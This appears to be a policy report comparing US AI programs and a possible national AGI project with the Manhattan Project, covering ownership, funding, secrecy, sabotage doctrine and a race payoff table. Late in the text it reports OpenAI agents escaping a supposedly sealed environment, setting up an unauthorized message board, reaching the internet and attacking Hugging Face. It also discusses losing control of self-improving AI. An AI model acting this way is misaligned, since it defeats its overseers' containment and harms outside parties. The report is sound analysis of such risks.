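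The Accord is voluntary and appears to have no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". He has ruled out federal regulation of AI, although some industry leaders had asked for it in the preceding weeks. RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) quotes Clayton as saying on 16 October that the Force had agreed on "a protocol and path" for ensuring that the companies implement the Accord. This gives officials a reason to keep asking about it, but a company that stopped cooperating would lose only goodwill. Goodwill might matter a lot to a firm that sells to the government but very little to one that thought a rival was about to overtake it.

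DuPont also promised little in its wartime contract, but it worked toward a goal the government had set. The six companies in the Accord keep their own goals and schedules and still compete with one another. Aschenbrenner expected the leading labs to merge under government leadership, but the Accord does not move them toward that.

### Who owns the results

Under the Genesis Mission, research teams typically keep their inventions, and the government gets the right to use them. The executive order asked Wright to write clear policies on ownership and licensing, but it did not claim the results for the public. At Hanford, the government owned the reactors and took all the patents. That kind of ownership would be the most direct way for the government to gain authority over AI development.

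The chip industry has a recent example of partial public ownership. In August 2025 the administration agreed to take almost 10 percent of Intel, paying with $8.9 billion in federal grants that the company had been awarded but not yet received. The government took no seat on the board. A similar stake in a frontier lab would give taxpayers a share of its profits, which may be a good reason to want one, but it would not let an official decide what the lab trains or when it stops.

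Full nationalization would supply that authority, at least formally. The government would own the data centers and the weights of existing models, but it would still need the people who know how to train the next ones, and they could resign. DuPont left Hanford after the war even though the government owned the site.

### Scored against Groves

Groves could move quickly mainly because he had four powers: command over the whole program, a large budget, a priority rating for scarce equipment, and the right to take land and build on it. The scores below are judgments based on what each program could do by late November 2026.

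| Power | Groves | Genesis Mission | Super Intelligence Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | Strong: one executive under a three-member committee | Partial: Wright directs his own department, other agencies direct theirs | None: it coordinates and recommends |
| Budget | Strong: nearly unlimited | Partial: yearly appropriations, agency pledges and company credits | None announced |
| Priority | Strong: AAA rating for urgent orders | Weak: the department controls its own computers, but suppliers owe it no preference | None |
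| Sites | Strong: three new sites, with factories and towns | Partial: existing laboratories and some new test facilities | None |

Genesis is strongest on sites, because it inherited them. Most of the mission's institutions are old, which has saved it time, because Gil started with thousands of staff and some of the fastest computers in the world. When Kratsios expanded the mission in July, however, he said that great American achievements had come from national mobilizations paired with new institutions.

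The Genesis Mission is weakest on priority for supplies, which Groves won by threatening Nelson. The executive order does not include the DX rating that the congressional commission had recommended a year earlier. If AI chips run short, the Energy Department has to wait like other customers or rely on companies to honor their pledges, and those companies want the same chips for their own models. Gil could ask for a rating, since much of the mission's work concerns energy and defense, but he would have to explain why a simulation of a fusion machine should go ahead of another customer's order. That would be harder to justify than priority for a bomb.

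## Where the comparison holds and where it fails

Congress could give the Genesis Mission, or a successor, every power that Groves had, but those powers might not work as well for AI as they did for the bomb. Groves's problem was unusual because he knew what the finished product had to do and the government was its only possible customer.

The comparison can be useful even where the two cases differ. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and found that much of their value did not depend on AI closely resembling nuclear technology. For example, nuclear history gives researchers a vocabulary for rivalry between states, and it helps to know that a policy that worked for uranium would fail for software. Copying an organization requires a closer resemblance, because the conditions that made it work must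 also be present.

### Recognizing success

AGI has no equivalent of the Trinity test. Martin and Halina point out in their 2019 essay, *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, that the wartime engineers had a clear problem, how to pack enough fissile atoms into a small enough space. Researchers cannot agree on what counts as general intelligence even in animals. Around that time, a former official of the Pentagon's research agency thought it would probably take a Manhattan Project to build an AI system as competent as a three-year-old, a much less ambitious goal than the one Congress's commission set in 2024.

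Martin and Halina also argue that physicists had done the hard science before the project began. That is a little too strong, since the plutonium gun failed in 1944, but by 1942 the physicists did know which quantities they had to measure.

A government could avoid the problem by choosing a narrower goal with a clear test, such as finding flaws in software better than any human expert. Martin and Halina accept this but note that it would produce many separate projects, each needing its own justification.

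In *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, Levin and Maas (2020) ask instead how anyone could tell when a single crash program would be enough to achieve AGI. They use "surface area" to mean how easily researchers can divide a problem into parts and work on them simultaneously. If the United States had spent 40 percent of its output on military uses of nuclear physics in 1932, it probably still would not have had a bomb by 1935, because nobody would have known what to spend the money on. Levin and Maas say a field is on the "runway" once the surface area is large enough for money to buy rapid progress.

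Levin and Maas thought in 2020 that AGI research had probably not reached the stage where a huge budget could greatly speed it up. They allowed that there might never be such a stage, because a single unexpected idea might be all that was missing. Governments can also misjudge when a field has reached that stage. From 1983 to 1993, the Pentagon's research agency spent about $100 million a year on a program that, in Levin and Maas's view, aimed to build what people now call AGI, with only a primitive idea of what that would take.

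Levin and Maas propose six signs that a field is on the runway. They did not score the bomb or AI in 2026 against these signs, so the entries below are this report's rough judgments.

| Sign | The bomb in December 1942 | AGI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A list of smaller problems that add up to the whole | Yes: make the fuel, then bring it together fast enough | No agreed list |
| Known relation between resources and results | Rough: output per tank, but not how much fuel a bomb needed | Partial: more computing improves many measured skills, but nobody knows how much AGI needs |
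| Progress depends more on capital than on rare talent | Yes, for making the fuel | Increasingly, because of chips and data centers |
| Several approaches to each bottleneck | Yes | Partly: several labs with similar methods |
| Fast feedback from tests | Slow for factories | Fast for software |
| Well-informed organizations behave as if the goal is close | Yes | Yes, judging by their spending |

The last sign has changed most since 2020, when Levin and Maas observed that no AI lab had secured even multibillion-dollar annual funding. But the spending is weaker evidence than it looks, because companies can also earn money from AI that falls well short of AGI. The first two signs matter more for a crash program, because its leader can use them to decide what to buy.

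### Who owns the industry

Nobody sold enriched uranium in 1942, so the government paid to create the industry and owned what it made. AI companies already own or rent the computers, employ the researchers and hold the models. Poneman (2024), in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, writes that it is too late for any government to monopolize AI development. Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* calls this the most crucial difference between the two undertakings, because the government "initiated and oversaw" everything about the bomb. The government did oversee the project, but refugee physicists and a British committee had to persuade it to start.

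Ownership affects who can set terms. DuPont had no other customer for plutonium, and its contract let the Army decide what to do with the product. An AI lab sells much the same model to thousands of customers, so it can afford to refuse one of them.

One lab, Anthropic, has done so. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) describes how the company lost its Defense Department contract because it would not give way on uses connected to lethal autonomous weapons and surveillance. The department then designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which, according to Gibbons, the courts have found unlawful. The government could end the contract and try to punish the company, but Anthropic kept its model and its other customers.

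Supporters of a national project could reasonably reply that this is why the government needs its own model, since a private company should not decide how the country defends itself. Gibbons shares part of their worry. She writes that executives such as Sam Altman and Dario Amodei make decisions that could eventually harm millions of people but, unlike a president with nuclear weapons, have no democratic mandate. She wants oversight and regulation of every company involved, which would limit the executives without giving a president control of the models.

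The other argument for state power is security, as Aschenbrenner argued. *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, credits the scientists with the wartime breakthroughs but says the Army made them possible by building and guarding the secret cities. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that the government has revoked the only binding federal rule aimed specifically at frontier AI, a rule that required developers of large models to share their safety test results.

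The wartime sites show that the Army could protect work done by private contractors. Today, soldiers could guard a company's data center and intelligence officers could vet its staff without the government owning the model. So the need for security supports government protection more clearly than government ownership. The case for ownership is stronger if the danger is that the company itself will misuse the model or lose control of it.

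### The money

Martin and Halina wrote in 2019 that no AI program came near the Manhattan Project's funding, and that only a wealthy state was likely to provide funding on that scale, probably in wartime. Levin and Maas calculated that spending the same share of national output as the project did at its peak would have meant about $80 billion a year in 2020, which they thought the private sector effectively couldn't afford. Private companies have since far exceeded that figure. Tom's Hardware (2026) reports that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned capital spending of about $725 billion for 2026.

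| | Spending in the year | US output | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1944 | $0.9 billion | $220 billion | 0.4% |
| Four technology companies, 2026 | $725 billion | about $30,000 billion | 2.4% |

The companies' share is six times the project's. This overstates AI spending somewhat, because the total includes Amazon's warehouses, ordinary cloud computing and data centers outside the United States. But even if only a sixth of the money went to advanced AI, it would still match the Manhattan Project's share in its peak year. Lack of money is no longer a good objection to the comparison or a good argument for a government program.

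A government program could still direct the money differently. The four companies compete, and each builds what it expects customers to pay for. Groves spent everything on one goal and could build a plant that he expected to be useless after the war.

The economic historian Adam Tooze thinks the analogy fails mainly because of where the money comes from. In *Against historic normalization*, Tooze (2026) says "political economy" separates the present from the Manhattan Project, and he repeats a colleague's remark that winding down the project would not have caused a stock market crash. Halting the AI boom might cause one. The Arabic edition of his newspaper column, *AI Is Not the New 'Manhattan Project'*, describes the bomb program as a model of state industrial policy and AI as the product of a period when research budgets moved from government to business. The companies first paid for AI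 from their own cash but have come to depend more on Wall Street. When their leaders warn of disaster and ask for regulation, people suspect them of protecting their market position.

Tooze is right that investors give companies a reason to keep going. But the Manhattan Project had no shareholders, and it continued after Germany was no longer competing to build a bomb, partly because the government had already paid for the factories. Private interests became involved later. Tooze cites a Brookings Institution estimate that the United States spent $5.5 trillion on nuclear arms between 1940 and 1996, in 1990s dollars. Much of that money went to contractors, who tried to keep the government alarmed. Public money would remove the threat of a market crash, but it would not by itself make a program easy to stop.

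### What secrecy could still protect

Groves tried to keep the existence of the project secret. Nobody could do that for AI, because researchers published the basic methods years ago and anyone can download the trained weights of "open-weight" models. Chessen and Martell argue in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) that these methods have spread irreversibly since 2017, when researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind most current language models. They expect that trying to keep the knowledge secret would fail and would slow American progress.

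Unlike nuclear weapons, AI is also released commercially. Gibbons explains that the American military aims for "surety", its term for keeping nuclear weapons safe, secure and under positive control. An AI company makes money by distributing its product as widely as it can.

The best reply is that a project does not have to hide everything. The physics of fission was also public before the war, and the most important wartime secrets were about engineering. AI companies already keep many of their latest training methods secret, and they can hold back models too. Gibbons mentions that Anthropic at first shared Claude Mythos 5 only with trusted organizations so they could fix weaknesses in their software, and that OpenAI delayed its most advanced model.

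The engineering secrets of AI would be harder to keep, however, and losing them would do more damage. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose study of the bomb project Hatz summarizes, expects the main ideas would leak about as fast as they did in the 1940s, even with security like that of Los Alamos. Rivals would stay close behind, leaving very little time for safety research just before the final step. After Soviet spies got a description of the bomb, their government still needed years to make the plutonium, whereas a spy who copied a model's weights would need only enough computers to run it.

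Secrecy could also make the public less willing to use AI. Chessen and Martell point to nuclear power, which they say has killed 11 people in the United States in 70 years but lost public trust because people associated it with weapons and feared radiation. They expect a secret military AGI program to arouse similar suspicion. Their example gives some support to this view, although accidents abroad and the high cost of reactors also hurt nuclear power. The worry applies mainly to a program whose product is also meant for civilians, and Groves did not have to consider civilian adoption.

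### One project or several labs

In the 1930s many of Europe's best physicists fled to the United States, where the war gave them and their American colleagues a common purpose. Martin and Halina think this concentration of talent was historically unusual and would be hard to repeat. AI researchers work for competing companies, and many would be appalled if the government moved them to a remote laboratory under strict secrecy.

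The wartime government had less power over scientists than this suggests. Oppenheimer had to persuade most of the senior ones to join, and Rabi turned him down. But Los Alamos could offer work that existed nowhere else and a part in the war. A government lab today would have to compete with companies that offer similar work, large computers and very high pay. The National Interest's *China Is Winning the AI Race With America’s Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025) argues that the project succeeded because of skilled people and steady research funding, and that China has learned this better than the United States. A country could act on that lesson without merging its AI efforts into one project.

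Aschenbrenner and Hastings-Woodhouse both argue that a single project could slow down more easily. Hatz describes a model by Stafford and colleagues that partly supports them, because in it races between closely matched competitors are especially dangerous. In the same model, investing in safety can increase the overall risk by encouraging competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner, which weakens the hope that safety research will solve the problem.

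The main drawback of a merger is that it concentrates power. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from the claim that superintelligence would let one state dominate every other. If that is true, the few people in charge of it would also have a decisive advantage over the rest of their own country, which would make a coup much easier. A race would make this worse, because officials would have to design the controls quickly and in secret. The wartime project did not raise this problem in the same form, because Groves could not have used two bombs to govern the country.

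*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests a partnership between companies and several allied governments led by the United States. It argues that only big technology companies, national governments or such an alliance could build advanced AI, and that a group of accountable democracies would have fewer legitimacy problems than one country alone. The Manhattan Project is a partial precedent, because British scientists worked on it under an agreement between Britain and the United States. But in 1946 Congress passed a law that cut off most of the cooperation, and Britain had to build its own bomb.

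### Rivals who can see the site

Germany could not bomb Oak Ridge or Hanford and apparently never learned what they were for. A large AI project would have no such protection. The best-known version of this objection appears in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. The paper depicts the commission's program as a compound in the American desert, full of AI chips and top researchers, many of them necessarily Chinese nationals. The compound would be visible to satellites and within range of missiles. China would have little reason to wait until the United States either dominated it or lost control of the AI.

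"Superintelligence Strategy" expects states to respond to a rival's bid for AI supremacy with "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, named after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state would begin by spying on the rival's project. Next it might tamper with training data or quietly degrade a training run so that the finished model performed badly. If that failed, it could use malicious software to attack the cooling systems or a nearby power plant, and as a last resort it could bomb the data center. Burying the computers would take three to five times as long as building above ground, and would not keep out hackers or disloyal employees. Because every state could sabotage every other's project, none would dare to bid for supremacy.

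The news report *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a 'Manhattan Project'* (Nolan, 2025) emphasizes the paper's calls for openness and international cooperation. The paper treats these as secondary to the threat of sabotage, which is supposed to work without a treaty.

The Second World War partly supports their prediction, because the Allies sent saboteurs against the Norwegian plant that supplied Germany's heavy water. Later history supports it less. The paper itself notes that Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling the Chinese nuclear program in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place, and both countries got the bomb. A government that can retaliate is much more dangerous to attack than occupied Norway was. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* responds to such doubts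 by arguing that the tension comes from building superintelligence at all, rather than from the MAIM proposal, because a rival might treat building it as an act of war.

That reply also weakens the case against a government project in particular. Private data centers are also visible to satellites, and Hendrycks and colleagues say that several corporate "AI Manhattan Projects" are already under way. A government project would add an official declaration of intent and might replace several targets with one.

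Katzke and Futerman reach a similar conclusion with a more careful argument. They accept, for the sake of argument, the two assumptions behind a race: that the first state with superintelligence could defeat even a nuclear power, and that governments know this. Rivals would then have the strongest possible reason to steal an American project's work or to attack it. If spying succeeded, the American lead would shrink, and if it failed, an attack would become more likely.

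They consider three ways to avoid this and think none would work. Rivals might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then there would be no race to win. The United States might hide its progress, but the project would need too much power, equipment and staff to stay secret. Or China might hold off because it expected to win, but only if the race was so close that neither side had time for safety.

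Fear can still make racing look sensible. In one of their examples, American officials believe that building superintelligence carries a 10 percent risk of losing control of it. They also see a 20 percent chance that China will build it if they do not, which they consider as bad as losing control. They go ahead because 10 percent is the smaller risk.

According to the paper, two governments in this position face a "trust dilemma". The table shows the payoff to one government, using the paper's illustrative numbers.

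| | The other side holds back | The other side races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

Each government does best by holding back if the other does too, and by racing if the other races. Suppose holding back is worth 10 if the rival also holds back and 0 if the rival races, while racing is worth 2 and 1 in those cases. If a government thinks its rival will hold back with probability p, holding back is worth 10p on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is the better choice whenever p is above one-ninth, or about 11 percent.

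This result depends heavily on the value of 2 given to winning the race alone. If winning were worth 9, a government would need more than 50 percent confidence before it held back. If winning were worth more than 10, the government would race whatever the other side did, making the situation a prisoner's dilemma. Levin and Maas expect this once AGI is on the runway. Katzke and Futerman give winning a low value because they think the winner would probably face a war, lose control of the AI or lose its own democracy. A president who thought those dangers were small would give winning a higher value.

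Katzke and Futerman hope inspections could build the necessary trust, because they expect a superintelligence project to look very different from civilian AI. That difference seems doubtful as long as companies use the same kinds of chips to train their most capable models and to serve ordinary customers. A separate government project might be easier to inspect.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that an AI race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into a war. Such a war could cut off the Taiwanese chips that the race depends on.

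### A product that can do research

AI models already help to build their successors, whereas enriched uranium could not help anyone design a better enrichment plant. This may be the biggest difference between the two cases.

Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "intelligence recursion" for AI research in which AI systems design the next generation without human involvement. They imagine a system that does research at 100 times human speed, copied 10,000 times. In theory the copies would equal a million researchers, but Hendrycks and colleagues assume that research overall would go only ten times faster, which would still fit ten years of progress into one. They think people would probably lose control of such a process if it ran at full speed.

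The companies' own figures show that AI does a growing share of the work, though people are still in charge. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) says the company's model Claude wrote over 80 percent of the code added to its software in May 2026. A September post from Anthropic estimates that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, September 2026) claims that OpenAI has built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security adds that people had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours.

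A simple formula shows how far this is from a recursion. If AI takes over a share f of the work and does it instantly, while people do the rest at their usual speed, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − f)

With f at 26 percent, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. For it to go ten times as fast, f would have to be 90 percent. The share of work that Claude leads only approximates f, since people still supervise that work and Claude also helps with the rest. Designing experiments faster also doesn't shorten the wait for computers to run them. But that share rose from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months, so today's small gain is weak evidence of how large next year's will be.

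If AI systems can do the research, the case for a crash program could be stronger. Levin and Maas thought that scarce talent might limit a sprint, because hiring twice as many scientists does not produce twice as many discoveries. With such systems, a government could add researchers by buying chips. A small lead might then grow, whereas the American lead in nuclear weapons shrank until the Soviet test of 1949.

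It also makes the project harder to control, because the AI systems being tested would also be doing some of the work. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents was working on a task in what the company believed was a sealed environment. As Gibbons tells it, they set up an unauthorized message board, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, found a way onto the internet and attacked the company Hugging Face to get information for their task. Groves's security officers watched for spies and careless talk, whereas an AI project would also have to watch for plans made by the AI itself.

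A government site might have contained the agents, as a supporter of state control could argue, but the Manhattan Project offers no evidence either way, because its fences and background checks were designed for people. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to keep the risk of losing control near three in a million, the limit that Compton supposedly set for igniting the atmosphere. They fear that states in a race might accept a risk of 10 percent or more. A national project would need a way to stop if the risk rose that high, and Groves's project never had one for any risk.

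### The electric grid and Apollo

Martin and Halina suggest comparing AI with the electric grid instead. Private companies built the grid piece by piece, people argued over who should control it, and it needed regulation before it could work on a large scale. The grid is a much better model than the bomb for how AI spreads through the economy. It gives less guidance about a sudden danger, such as AI that starts improving itself, because the grid's builders had no similar worry.

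Chessen and Martell prefer the Apollo Moon program because it was public and civilian, and because its technology had many uses. They say Apollo and the Manhattan Project each cost about 0.4 percent of national output a year, but that was the share in each program's peak year.

Their version for AI would have the government:

- help schools and small businesses learn to use AI
- pay for practical uses in health care, education and public services
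- support technical approaches that companies neglect
- fund research on safety and security
- build a national collection of data
- expand the electricity supply, especially nuclear power
- negotiate with China to avoid a dangerous escalation

Chessen and Martell doubt that the United States would win a contest based purely on construction. China planned to build 150 new nuclear reactors between 2020 and 2035, and they say its yearly power generation is growing five times as much as America's. They would rather the United States compete on how well the whole country uses AI, which they expect to matter more than inventing it first.

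This list is sensible, but it isn't much like Apollo. NASA had one goal, one deadline and one customer, much as Groves did, and television viewers could see whether it had succeeded. Apollo was also openly a race with the Soviet Union, so the name alone would not reassure China, though it would probably cause less worry than a reference to the atomic bomb, since landing on the Moon threatened nobody. The program Chessen and Martell describe has many aims and users, which makes it closer to the Genesis Mission than to Apollo or the Manhattan Project.

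Their third item has the best wartime precedent. Companies have put most of their money into transformers, and if a different approach proves necessary, the United States might have few people working on it. The Navy kept working on thermal diffusion after two committees had rejected it, and Oak Ridge later needed it. Supporting a few neglected approaches to AI would cost very little compared with $725 billion and would not require the government to take over any lab.
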